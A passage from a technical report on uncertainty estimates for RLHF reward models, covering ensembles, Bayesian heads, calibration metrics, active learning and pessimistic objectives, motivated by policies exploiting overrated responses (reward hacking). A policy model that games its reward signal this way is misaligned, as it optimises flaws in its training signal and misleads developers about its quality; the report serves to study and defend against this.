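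The fourth estimator, a Bayesian linear head, replaces the ensemble with a formula. The costs compare as follows.

| Estimator | What the developer trains | Work to score one response |
|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | A whole model per member | One full pass per member |
| Output heads | Small networks on a frozen model | One full pass, then the heads |
| Low-rank adapters | An adapter and output layer per member | One full pass per member |
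| Test-time dropout | One policy | One pass each through the policy and reference policy, then the final layer once per mask |
| Bayesian linear head | One linear layer | One full pass, then a matrix product |

*RewardUQ* tested output heads and the Bayesian head on models of up to 32 billion parameters, but tested adapters and dropout only up to 4 billion because those two methods needed too much computing.

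### A linear head worked through

In the Bayesian linear head, the reward is a weighted sum of the embedding, $r = \theta^\top z$. Before seeing any comparisons, the developer assumes that the weights $\theta$ are normally distributed around zero with variance $1/\lambda$. The comparisons then narrow the range of plausible weights. A standard shortcut, the Laplace approximation, treats that range as a normal distribution around the best fit with covariance $H^{-1}$. In the simplified form that *RewardUQ* uses,

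$$H = \lambda I + \sum (z_w - z_l)(z_w - z_l)^\top, \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z},$$

where the sum runs over the training comparisons, $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the embeddings of the winner and loser, and $u$ is the standard deviation of the reward.

A comparison adds information only about the features on which its two responses differ. Suppose the embedding has two features, $\lambda = 1$, and the developer has 99 comparisons in which the responses differ by one unit on the first feature and not at all on the second. Then $H = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$. A response with embedding $(1, 0)$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/100} = 0.1$, while one with embedding $(0, 1)$ has a standard deviation of 1, the same as before any data was collected. To reduce the latter to 0.1, the developer would need 99 more comparisons in which the responses differ by one unit on the second feature alone.

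This is the behaviour a developer wants, but it depends on the features. Suppose one answer cites a real court case, another cites an invented one, and the language model gives both the embedding $(1, 0)$. Both answers get the same reward and the same small uncertainty of 0.1, so the uncertainty estimate doesn't flag the invented case. More comparisons along the first feature would reduce both uncertainties further.

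The simplification also makes the standard deviations smaller. The full formula multiplies each comparison's term by $p(1-p)$, which is at most a quarter, where $p$ is the predicted chance that the winner is preferred. *RewardUQ* leaves this factor out because it changes with $\theta$, and the whole sum would have to be recomputed each time. With a factor of a quarter, the standard deviation along the first feature would be about 0.2 instead of 0.1. *RewardUQ* sets its bounds at half a standard deviation either side of the reward for this method, and at two standard deviations for output heads and dropout. A normal variable falls within half a standard deviation of its mean only 38% of the time, so these bounds make more sense as adjustable thresholds than as literal confidence intervals.

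### Offsets that look like disagreement

Ensembles also have a scale problem, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the gap between scores and doesn't fix each head's overall level. Suppose one head scores responses A and B at 3 and 2, while another scores them at −3 and −4. Both heads predict that 73% of people prefer A, yet the standard deviation of A's two scores is 4.2.

Developers therefore have to centre the scores before comparing them. *RewardUQ* centres them during training with a penalty on $\big(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l)\big)^2$, which it credits to *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of reward-model ensembles. In the example, the penalty moves both heads' scores to 0.5 and −0.5, and the false disagreement disappears. *RewardUQ* calls this step crucial and often overlooked, although tuning set the penalty on the output heads to zero for three of its ten starting models. For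 those three, a second penalty, which keeps each head close to its random starting weights, may have kept the offsets from drifting.

Scores centred on the training pairs may not be centred on a new prompt. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that even when all judges share a common scale overall, each can have its own offset on a particular prompt. For example, one judge might score every poem two points high and every program two points low, so that its offsets average zero. Afrin and Shihab split the expected disagreement into a part from these offsets and a part from errors on individual responses.

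Prompt offsets don't change which response a single head ranks first, but they can hide differences in uncertainty between responses. Suppose the heads' offsets on a prompt have a standard deviation of 4, and one response adds an independent spread of 0.5 while another adds 2. The total standard deviations are then 4.03 and 4.47, so a penalty based on them would treat the two responses almost alike, although the second is four times as uncertain apart from the offset. Two methods fix this. One is to subtract each head's average score over the prompt's candidates. The other is to measure how much the heads disagree about the gap between two responses' scores, or about a preference probability, because the offset cancels in both.

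### What the tests measure

Calibration error is the usual first measure. The tester sorts the predicted preference probabilities into bins and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|f_m - p_m\big|,$$

where bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions, $p_m$ is their average probability and $f_m$ is how often they came true. If a reward model assigns 80% to a hundred pairs and gets 70 right, and assigns 60% to another hundred and gets 60 right, its calibration error is 0.05.

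A model can have a low calibration error and still make large mistakes on individual pairs. Suppose it predicts 70% for a hundred pairs, but the true share is 90% for half of them and 50% for the other half. About 70% of the predictions will come true, so the calibration error is near zero even though every prediction is off by 20 points.

*RewardUQ* also checks the bounds. It combines A's upper bound with B's lower bound to get the highest plausible chance that people prefer A to B. The bound calibration error measures how far observed frequencies exceed these limits. Very wide bounds pass this test automatically, so it needs to be paired with a measure that rewards narrow ones.

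The confident-true and confident-false rates test uncertainty estimates on held-out pairs of responses. A prediction counts as confident if the two responses' reward intervals do not overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all test pairs with confident, correct predictions, and the confident-false rate is the share with confident, wrong ones. The confident-false rate matters more for the safeguard, because a policy can exploit a confident mistake with little penalty.

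The overlap rule is stricter than it needs to be, because two responses to the same prompt often share uncertainty. In the linear example, responses with embeddings $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$ each have a reward with a standard deviation of about 1, because both lie partly along the neglected feature. That feature cancels when the rewards are subtracted, so their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.1. With bounds at one standard deviation, the intervals would still overlap unless the gap between the estimated rewards exceeded about 2.

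To rank the methods, *RewardUQ* combines the rates into one score,

$$\frac{CT}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{CF}{F + 0.2T},$$

where $T$ and $F$ are the shares of correct and wrong predictions, and $CT$ and $CF$ are the confident-true and confident-false rates. This score has a weakness. Suppose a model is right on 80% of pairs, with a confident-true rate of 40% and a confident-false rate of 4%. It scores 0.37. Now shrink every interval to zero width, so that the model is confident about everything, including all of its mistakes. The score goes up to 0.40. *RewardUQ* also imposes limits on calibration error when it tunes each method, but a model with well-calibrated probabilities would pass those even with zero-width intervals. A high ranking therefore partly reflects accuracy, and doesn't by itself show that the uncertainty is informative.

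### The *RewardUQ* comparison

*RewardUQ* tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with about 62,000 training pairs. To see whether the results held, it then trained on the Skywork preference data (about 77,000 pairs) and the mixture used for the Tulu 3 model (about 273,000 pairs). All final tests used RewardBench, with scores averaged over its chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning categories.

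The comparison also varied the starting model, using two series. Qwen3, a family of general language models, was tested at sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward-V2 was made by further training Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on about 26 million preference pairs.

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of output heads beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice between these two methods. Both keep the language model frozen, and they did much better when built on a Skywork model. With a general Qwen3 model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can change how the model represents the text. The Skywork models improved both accuracy and the confident-true rate, so the result is not just due to accurate models getting higher ranking scores. *RewardUQ*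 notes that most earlier work started from general models and could have done better.

However, the uncertainty estimate from a head on top of a Skywork model reflects only the new comparisons, of which there are at most 273,000. It treats the embedding, which was learned from 26 million earlier comparisons, as certain. If those earlier comparisons trained the model to ignore some flaw, every head will miss it too.

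Larger models brought diminishing returns. They were more accurate, but their confident-false rate fell more slowly than their confident-true rate rose, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 50%, and were slightly overconfident when their predictions were further from 50%.

Calibration differed much less between the methods. The calibration error was typically below 0.10 and the bound error below 0.04. The clearest exception was the ensemble of output heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose bound error rose sharply. A developer who looked only at average calibration would therefore see little reason to prefer one estimator to another, even though they clearly differed in how often they made confident mistakes.

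The study trained no policies, to keep the quality of the estimates separate from the many other things that affect reinforcement learning. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it leaves open whether the best-ranked estimator would also do the most to prevent reward hacking.

### An early negative result

Gleave and Irving had already tested more directly whether ensemble uncertainty tracks error. They worked with human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, using language models of 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The ensemble's preference probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, including on summaries of news articles, which were not in the training data.

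Gleave and Irving tested whether the members of an ensemble disagree more on comparisons where the ensemble's prediction has a larger error. Measuring that error requires knowing the true share of people who prefer a summary, but each human label is a single noisy choice. So they trained a reward model on the full dataset and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then drew artificial labels from those probabilities, trained ensembles on a subset, and measured how far each prediction was from the known probability.

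Disagreement between ensemble members predicted error, but only slightly. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.25 for an ensemble of 3 and at best 0.36 for one of 42. The researchers calculated that the uncertainty explained at most 13% of the variation in error. With a correlation of 0.36, if you picked two comparisons at random, the one with more disagreement would have the larger error about 62% of the time, assuming the relationship has the usual bell-curve form. Training each member on a different sample of the data made no significant difference.

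Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members are too similar because they all start from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs little data because it stays close to that model, which also leaves the members little room to diverge. *Helping or Herding?* supports this explanation, reporting that shared pretraining data limits the diversity of reward models. Gleave and Irving suggest training several language models from scratch, which would be very expensive, or using ensembles of thousands of members.

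The correlation could be even weaker against real human judgement, because the "true" probabilities came from a reward model, and any mistake that model shared with the ensemble counted as correct. On the other hand, the experiment covered one narrow task and used models that are tiny by current standards.

### Choosing which comparisons to label

Active learning, which uses uncertainty estimates to choose which pairs to label, also tests those estimates. If they show where the reward model lacks data, labels collected there should improve it more than labels collected at random. With the linear head, for instance, a developer could ask for labels on the pair with the largest $(z-z')^\top H^{-1}(z-z')$, the variance of the difference in reward.

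Gleave and Irving tested whether uncertainty estimates could help choose which comparisons to label, using a 417-million-parameter model and a budget of 4,096 labels. At each step they drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human label for the one that seemed most informative. One rule picked the comparison whose predicted probability was closest to 50%. They suspected that this favoured comparisons on which people disagree, making the labels noisy, so they also tried two rules based on the ensemble. None of the three rules did significantly better than choosing at random.

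This result is weaker evidence against the estimates than the low correlation is. Even after training on all 92,858 comparisons, a model of this size agreed with human labels only about 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A better choice of 4,096 labels could therefore have shown only a small advantage.

More recent studies disagree, partly because they test different things. In the most favourable, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, and they picked the pair on which an ensemble of 100 output heads disagreed most about the preference probability. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy matched one trained the ordinary way on 200,000.

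Each head in that ensemble also contains a second network with fixed random weights. Training can cancel the effect of these networks where there are data, but elsewhere their differences remain, so the heads' outputs still differ. The additional networks add less than 5% to the size of the model.

Uncertainty accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The ordinary method collected every label on responses from the starting model, while the new one used responses from the policy as it improved. Asghari and colleagues conclude that this online training and uncertainty-guided choice each brought large gains. The labels came from a simulator, a larger reward model that chose between responses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so the main assumption about how people choose in the reward model being trained was guaranteed to hold. The simulator also judged the final policies. The paper's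 projection of a thousandfold saving at a million labels extrapolates well beyond the data.

Their examples suggest why even a rough estimate can help here. When asked to classify the sentiment of a passage, the model gave "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." among its sixteen answers. The heads disagreed least about that pair, and labelling it would have added almost nothing to the reward model's training. They disagreed most about "positive" and "Neutral". To save labels this way, an estimator only has to detect near-duplicates, which is much easier than detecting a subtle error in a polished response.

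*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine rules for choosing a pair from the responses of 30 language models, with a language model as the annotator. It used each resulting dataset to train a reward model, tested on RewardBench 2, and a policy with DPO, tested on four benchmarks. The table gives the gain over the starting model for six of the rules.

| Rule for choosing the pair | Reward model | Policy after DPO |
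|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Most uncertain pair | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Best and worst of all 30, as scored by the annotator | +0.318 | +0.111 |
| Always a large and a small Qwen model | +0.100 | +0.137 |
| Highest and lowest of two random draws from the estimated rewards | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.339 | +0.120 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences as noise if they are below 0.02 for reward models or 0.008 for policies. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair was no better than choosing at random for the reward model, and worse for the policy. The last two rules, which combine uncertainty with a large expected difference in quality, did much better on both.

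Most of the benefit for the policy seems to come from the quality gap. The rule that always pairs a large Qwen model with a small one produced the best policy, and it uses no uncertainty estimates or annotation. The estimates may still help to find a large gap with less work, since scoring all 30 responses takes far more work than judging two. But none of the nine rules picks pairs by the largest gap in average estimated reward alone, so the experiment can't show how much the uncertainty itself contributes.

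*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a largely negative result for DPO with labels collected during training. Its active selection method first picks the prompts on which the policy's own responses are least predictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. The method gave no consistent gain in win rate over random selection and took about 20 times as long per cycle. With GPT-5-mini as judge, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to be harmless beat its starting point 85% of the time after random selection and 66% after active selection.

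Active selection seemed to prevent some collapses. A small Gemma model trained with random selection lost 9.6 points of benchmark accuracy on average, with very large variation between runs, while active selection left its accuracy unchanged. Each average comes from only three runs. The method also uses no ensemble and does not estimate how uncertain the reward is. A policy can produce varied responses simply because the prompt allows many good answers, so the results are better evidence about this selection rule than about estimation uncertainty.

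Active learning has done better where a label has a definite right answer. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) concerns models that check the individual steps of a solution. Training on 256,000 actively selected examples gave consistently better results than training on 256,000 random ones. Data noise is probably much lower in the labels for these steps than in judgements of style or helpfulness, which would make it easier for a selection rule to find examples the model can learn from.

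The active-learning evidence qualifies Gleave and Irving's result but does not overturn it. Large ensembles can reduce the number of labels needed when the policy generates new responses to choose from, but uncertainty alone does not reliably identify which pairs are worth labelling. None of these studies repeats the more basic test of whether disagreement is larger where the error is larger.

Active selection also changes the mix of data the reward model learns from. Suppose a language model annotator is biased towards long answers on coding prompts and against them in casual chat, equally strongly. In an even mixture the two biases roughly cancel. If the reward model is more uncertain about code, active selection will pick mostly coding prompts for labelling, and the reward model will learn that longer is better. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026)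 shows mathematically that this can happen even when the annotator's errors balance out on the original mixture.

### Responses from an optimised policy

Training a policy shifts the responses in a similar way, but much further. A held-out set contains responses from before optimisation began to favour overrated ones, so errors that are rare in that set can become common during training.

Suppose a reward model scores 99% of responses correctly and greatly overrates the other 1% without showing any uncertainty about them. Only about 2% of held-out pairs will contain an overrated response, so the confident-false rate will barely change. But best-of-n sampling with 100 candidates has a 63% chance of drawing at least one overrated response, and if it does, it will select one. Penalizing uncertainty would make this worse by lowering the other candidates' scores but not the overrated one's.

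Afrin and Shihab state the condition that would rule this out. They consider choosing the best of $K$ candidates by an ensemble's average score, and prove that the expected loss in quality, compared with the best candidate available, is at most

$$2\sqrt{2v\log K},$$

where $v$ limits how widely the ensemble's average error varies. The guarantee extends to a search that learns from earlier scores, as reinforcement learning does, but only if the errors stay within the same limit given everything the search has found so far. A test set collected before training cannot check that. Conformal intervals, which use held-out cases to set their width, face the same difficulty in their basic form, because they assume that new cases resemble the old ones.

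Testing on unfamiliar material helps only a little. Gleave and Irving's news summaries came from a different source than the training data, but none came from a policy optimised against the reward model under test. RewardBench has the same limitation, because its responses were fixed before the reward models in *RewardUQ* were trained.

A closer test would collect new labels on responses from successive checkpoints of the policy and compute the confident-false rate at each. If the rate rises during training, training is moving the policy toward errors that the estimates miss. Reflection already collects suitable labels for its Beam model. These labels would also be among the most useful for retraining the reward model, so a developer would have to set some aside for the test.

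## Theory: objectives that allow for uncertainty

A developer with an uncertainty estimate for every response can lower the reward of uncertain responses during training, or leave the rewards unchanged and limit how far the policy moves on those responses. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues for correcting the reward, because with a KL limit alone, training still maximises a wrong reward, only over a smaller set of policies.

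### Three ways to combine an ensemble's scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, define three rules for turning the scores $R_1, \dots, R_K$ of an ensemble into a single reward:

$$\text{mean: } \hat\mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i R_i, \qquad \text{worst case: } \min_i R_i, \qquad \text{variance-penalised: } \hat\mu - \lambda\hat\sigma^2,$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance of the scores and $\lambda$ is a weight that the developer chooses.

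The mean rule averages out errors that the members make independently. With four members, the standard deviation of the error halves. But the rule isn't cautious. If one member out of five overrates a response by 10 points, the average goes up by 2 points, and the policy can exploit that.

The worst-case rule uses the lowest score, so it doesn't overrate a response unless every member does. Suppose each of five members is equally likely to score too high or too low, independently of the others. All five will then score too high for about one response in 32, though the lowest score will usually be only slightly too high. The rule also depends on centring the scores, as described earlier, because a member that scored everything 10 points below the others would always supply the minimum.

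The mean rule and the worst-case rule can select different responses. Suppose four ensemble members score response A at 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0, and response B at 4, 4, 4 and −2. The mean rule selects B, by 2.5 to 2.0, while the worst-case rule selects A, by 1.9 to −2.

### One formula behind all three

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from one problem. Let $p(r)$ be the developer's belief about a response's reward. For an ensemble, it puts probability $1/K$ on each member's score. An imaginary adversary replaces $p$ with another distribution $Q$ to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays a price of $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence from $p$. The reward used in training is what the adversary can achieve:

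$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}.$$

To solve this, let $C = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and let $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/C$, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Writing out the KL divergences shows that, for every $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) = -\beta\log C + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*).$$

The last term is never negative, and it is zero when $Q = Q^*$. The minimum is therefore

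$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

a quantity known in finance as the entropic risk measure. For response B at $\beta = 5$, the adversary raises the weight on the dissenting score of −2 from 25% to 53%. That cuts the expected reward from 2.5 to 0.85, and the change costs 0.86, so B is worth 1.71.

The mean and worst-case rules are the two extremes of this formula. When $\beta$ is very large, the penalty for moving $Q$ away from $p$ keeps $Q$ at $p$, and the formula gives the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the penalty almost disappears, and the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score. For an ensemble, the value always lies between the lowest score and that score plus $\beta\log K$.

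The variance-penalised rule comes from expanding the formula in powers of $1/\beta$:

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots,$$

where $\kappa_3$ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is negative when the scores have a long lower tail. For a normal distribution, every term after the variance is zero. The formula then reduces exactly to $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$, which is the variance-penalised rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

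| Rule | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Exact formula, $\beta = 5$ | 2.00 | 1.71 |
| Normal approximation, $\beta = 5$ | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| Exact formula, $\beta = 0.5$ | 2.00 | −1.31 |
| Normal approximation, $\beta = 0.5$ | 1.99 | −6.50 |
| Worst case | 1.90 | −2.00 |

The exact formula switches from A to B when $\beta$ rises above about 7.6. The approximation is close at $\beta = 5$, but at $\beta = 0.5$ it falls to −6.5. The adversary could never reach that value by reweighting the members' actual scores, which can't give a result below −2. A value of −6.5 makes sense only if the four scores are a small sample from a normal distribution, in which a reward three standard deviations below the mean is possible.

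The approximate values also depend on how the variance is computed. Hahami and colleagues divide the sum of squared deviations by $K-1$, which gives B a variance of 9. Coste and colleagues divide by $K$, which gives 6.75 and changes the approximate values to 1.83 and −4.25. At $\beta = 5$, the exact value lies between the two approximations.

The variance penalty can also lower a response's reward when one member's score for it rises. If all four members score a response at 4, its reward is 4. If one of those scores rises to 14, the mean rises to 6.5, but the variance (dividing by $K$) rises to 18.75, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the reward drops to −2.9. Under the exact formula, raising a member's score never lowers the reward. At the matching value of $\beta = 1$, the reward in this example rises to 4.3.

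The formula applies to any collection of scores, whatever makes them differ. Zou and colleagues used it earlier for ratings from different readers, which vary because readers' tastes vary. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026), a method developed at Apple, applies it to scores for separate criteria, such as whether a medical answer is accurate and whether it is complete. A developer can be certain that an answer is accurate but incomplete, so the variance here doesn't measure uncertainty.

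Montero and colleagues also ran a test relevant to ensembles, replacing one criterion's labels with coin flips and measuring how much weight that criterion received. Taking the minimum gave it 2.1 times an equal share, while the softer formula gave it 1.2 times. A minimum gives the most influence to the lowest score, and a very noisy score is often the lowest. Neither version detected that the criterion had become unreliable.

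### Why the Bayesian version rewards uncertainty

Hahami and colleagues also derive the opposite result, by treating the choice of a response as a problem of inference. Imagine an event called success, which has probability $e^{r/\beta}$ when the reward is $r$ (after shifting rewards so that the largest possible one is 0). Take the reference policy as the prior over responses, and ask which response the model probably gave if it succeeded. Bayes' rule gives

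$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\;\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

If the reward is known, this is exactly the standard solution to preference training with a KL penalty. If it is uncertain, matching the two expressions gives an effective reward of

$$\tilde r = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big],$$

which differs from the adversary's formula only in its signs. Because the exponential curves upwards, this is never below the mean, and for a normal distribution it equals $\mu + \sigma^2/2\beta$. Response B is now worth 3.04 at $\beta = 5$ and 3.86 at $\beta = 0.5$, so its one terrible score has become an advantage over a response with the same mean and no disagreement.

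The optimism comes from conditioning on success. If B succeeded, the member that scored it at −2 was probably wrong, so the weight on that score falls from 25% to 9%. But nobody has seen B succeed, so the calculation revises the developer's beliefs about the reward without evidence.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains the same problem for an agent whose actions have random outcomes. One very good outcome can dominate the calculation even when terrible outcomes are likely, so the agent takes extreme risks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this optimism an artifact, since the agent in effect assumes it can influence which outcome occurs. The usual remedy is to infer the policy while holding the outcome probabilities fixed. For an uncertain reward, this means holding $p$ fixed, which makes the effective reward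 the plain mean.

So uncertainty alone is not a reason for a penalty. The reason usually given in preference training is that optimisation picks out overrated responses, but a developer with correct beliefs would already have allowed for that. In the equal-variance case from Gao and colleagues described earlier, only half of a high score's apparent advantage is real, and the same is true of a low score's apparent disadvantage, so the right correction pulls both scores towards the average.

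An ensemble's mean score does not necessarily include this correction, and a variance penalty is a rough substitute. The penalty lowers all uncertain scores, whereas the correction would lower the high ones and raise the low ones. The error on low scores matters less because optimisation rarely selects those responses.

### How large the penalty should be

Training already uses a coefficient $\beta$ to weight the KL penalty. Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's $\beta$ equal to it, which fixes $\lambda$ at $1/(2\beta)$, so $\lambda$ needs no separate tuning. They acknowledge that this choice is for simplicity and that the two coefficients play different roles.

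One advantage of tying $\lambda$ to the KL coefficient is that the best policy stays the same if a developer doubles both the coefficient and every reward, because the penalised rewards double too. With a fixed $\lambda$, the penalty would double relative to the rewards, which is how rescaling the scores reversed the choice between two responses in the earlier example.

But the resulting penalties are very different from the ones in use. For reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.1$ with a KL coefficient of 0.01, while the tied formula gives $\lambda = 50$ for that coefficient. The normal approximation would then give response B a reward of −447.5, while the exact formula would give it −1.99. Best-of-n sampling has no KL coefficient to tie the penalty to. Some recent training recipes also omit the KL penalty, and as $\beta$ goes to zero, the exact formula becomes the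 worst-case rule.

When the variance penalty is small, the approximation can be close to the exact value even if the scores are far from normally distributed, as it is for B at $\lambda = 0.1$. So the success of a small penalty in experiments doesn't imply that real ensembles have roughly symmetric scores with a single peak, as Hahami and colleagues suggest it does. Their other suggestion, that tuning $\lambda$ may compensate for badly calibrated variances, seems more plausible.

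Both the exact formula and the normal approximation are hard to estimate with a small ensemble. The normal approximation uses the variance, and with five members the typical error in the variance is about 71% of its true value. The exact formula gives a reward that is too high on average, because a small ensemble may lack the low-scoring member that would have brought it down. Hahami and colleagues recommend the normal approximation as the default for ensembles of this size. That seems reasonable when $\beta$ is large compared with the spread of the scores, but not with the KL coefficients common in practice.

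### Limiting movement where the reward is uncertain

Banerjee and colleagues leave the reward as it is and change the limit on the policy. They treat the estimated rewards as a long list, $\hat R$, with one entry for every prompt and response. Each entry equals the true reward $r^*$ plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and known variance $\sigma^2(x,y)$. The policy then maximises the estimated reward subject to

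$$\sum_{x,y}\sigma^2(x,y)\,\big(\pi(x,y)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(x,y)\big)^2 \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\pi(x,y)$ is the chance of drawing prompt $x$ and giving response $y$. Under these assumptions, the left side is the variance of the estimated improvement over the reference policy. A change of one percentage point on a response with a standard deviation of 10 uses up as much of the limit as a change of ten points on a response with a standard deviation of 1. As Gopalan put it in a 2024 talk on this joint work with Banerjee, the model shouldn't move too far in directions where the reward model isn't confident.

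The constraint differs from a pessimistic reward penalty in how it handles uncertain responses. Suppose the reference policy often gives a response with a low but very uncertain score. A penalty makes the policy abandon that response faster, whereas the constraint keeps its probability close to where it was. The constraint therefore makes the reference policy the safe default, which is sensible if that policy is acceptable, but less so if the uncertain response is harmful.

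The three-option example from the beginning of the report illustrates the constraint. In that example, the chance of doing worse than the starting policy falls from 39% to 0.15%. The starting policy picks each option equally often and earns 1.4833 on average. The percentages come from 1,000 sets of estimated rewards drawn around the true ones. Since 0.15% of 1,000 draws is 1.5 draws, the smaller figure is best read as "almost never".

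### The chance of doing worse than the start

Banerjee and colleagues prove that the variance-weighted policy is never more likely to do worse than the reference policy than a policy with an ordinary, unweighted limit is. Their proof ignores the simplex constraints, which require a policy's probabilities for each prompt to be nonnegative and sum to one.

Let $\Sigma$ be the diagonal matrix of variances. Without the simplex constraints, the best policy under the ordinary limit moves away from the reference policy in the direction $\hat R$. The best policy under the weighted limit moves in the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\hat R$, in which each estimated reward is divided by its variance. Their true gains are positive multiples of $r^{*\top}\hat R$ and $r^{*\top}\Sigma^{-1}\hat R$. Both quantities are normally distributed, so the chances that they are zero or below are

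$$P_{\text{ordinary}} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{r^{*\top}r^*}{\sqrt{r^{*\top}\Sigma\,r^*}}\right), \qquad P_{\text{weighted}} = \Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{r^{*\top}\Sigma^{-1}r^*}\right).$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the product of two vectors by the product of their lengths, completes the proof:

$$r^{*\top}r^* = \big(\Sigma^{1/2}r^*\big)^{\!\top}\big(\Sigma^{-1/2}r^*\big) \le \sqrt{r^{*\top}\Sigma\,r^*}\,\sqrt{r^{*\top}\Sigma^{-1}r^*}.$$

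Dividing by the first square root shows that $P_{\text{weighted}}$ is no larger than $P_{\text{ordinary}}$. Neither expression contains $\varepsilon$, so the result concerns only whether a policy ends up below its starting point, not how far below or how much it gains if it improves. Banerjee and colleagues note that the ordinary policy may earn more when the estimates are accurate.

Ignoring the simplex has an odd consequence. Adding 10 to every true reward and every estimate changes both probabilities, although it can't change which of two real policies is better. This can be repaired. For a single prompt, require the changes in probability to sum to zero. Let $u$ be the true rewards minus their plain average, and $v$ the true rewards minus their average weighted by $1/\sigma^2$. The two chances become

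$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{u^\top u}{\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma\,u}}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}\right).$$

Because $u$ sums to zero and differs from $v$ only by a constant, $u^\top u = u^\top v$, and Cauchy–Schwarz applies as before. The theorem therefore holds for real policies as long as the steps are too small to push any probability below zero. In a language model, almost every possible response starts with a probability near zero, so this condition will usually fail.

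The repaired formulas show that the weighted policy is much safer in the three-option example because it moves probability from the middle option to the best one and leaves the worst option, whose estimate is uncertain, almost alone. It therefore also gives up most of the gain from dropping the worst option. When the true rewards are 1, 1.5 and 2, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 3 for the worst option and 0.1 for the other two, the chance of doing worse is 37% for the ordinary policy and 0.02% for the weighted one. If the two reliable estimates have standard deviations of 0.3 instead, the weighted policy's chance rises to 11%.

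The benefit of weighting depends on how much the variances differ. If they are all equal, the weighted limit is the ordinary limit multiplied by a constant. Banerjee and Gopalan simulated a list of 1,000 rewards. With variances between 3 and 100, weighting cut the standard deviation of the policy's return from 0.13 to 0.04 and left the average almost unchanged. With variances between 70 and 100, the standard deviation fell only from 0.14 to 0.12.

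### Two theorems that need correcting

Before introducing the constraint, Banerjee and colleagues motivate it with a penalised objective. Let $d = \pi - \pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the change in the policy. The objective is

$$\hat R^\top d - \beta\sqrt{d^\top\Sigma\,d},$$

the estimated improvement minus $\beta$ of its standard deviations (so this $\beta$ isn't the KL coefficient). Their theorem states that its maximum is no greater than the best true improvement, with a probability of at least $1 - \exp(-N/\beta^2)$, where $N = |\mathcal X||\mathcal Y|$ is the number of prompts times the number of possible responses. That can't be right as printed. A larger penalty makes a lower bound safer, yet the stated probability falls as $\beta$ grows.

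The proof itself points to the correct version. It says that, except with probability $\delta$,

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum (\hat R - r^*)^2/\sigma^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{N\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

By Cauchy–Schwarz, the error in the estimated improvement is then at most $\sqrt{N\ln(1/\delta)}$ standard deviations, for every $d$ at once. Setting $\beta$ equal to that number and solving for $\delta$ gives a failure probability of $\exp(-\beta^2/N)$. The stated probability has this fraction inverted, as does the 2024 version of the work.

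The argument also supports a more useful conclusion than the theorem's, namely that the policy that maximizes the objective is no worse than the reference policy, except with probability $\delta$. The reference policy has an objective value of 0, so the maximum is at least 0. Because the bound covers every policy, the maximizing policy's true improvement over the reference is also at least 0.

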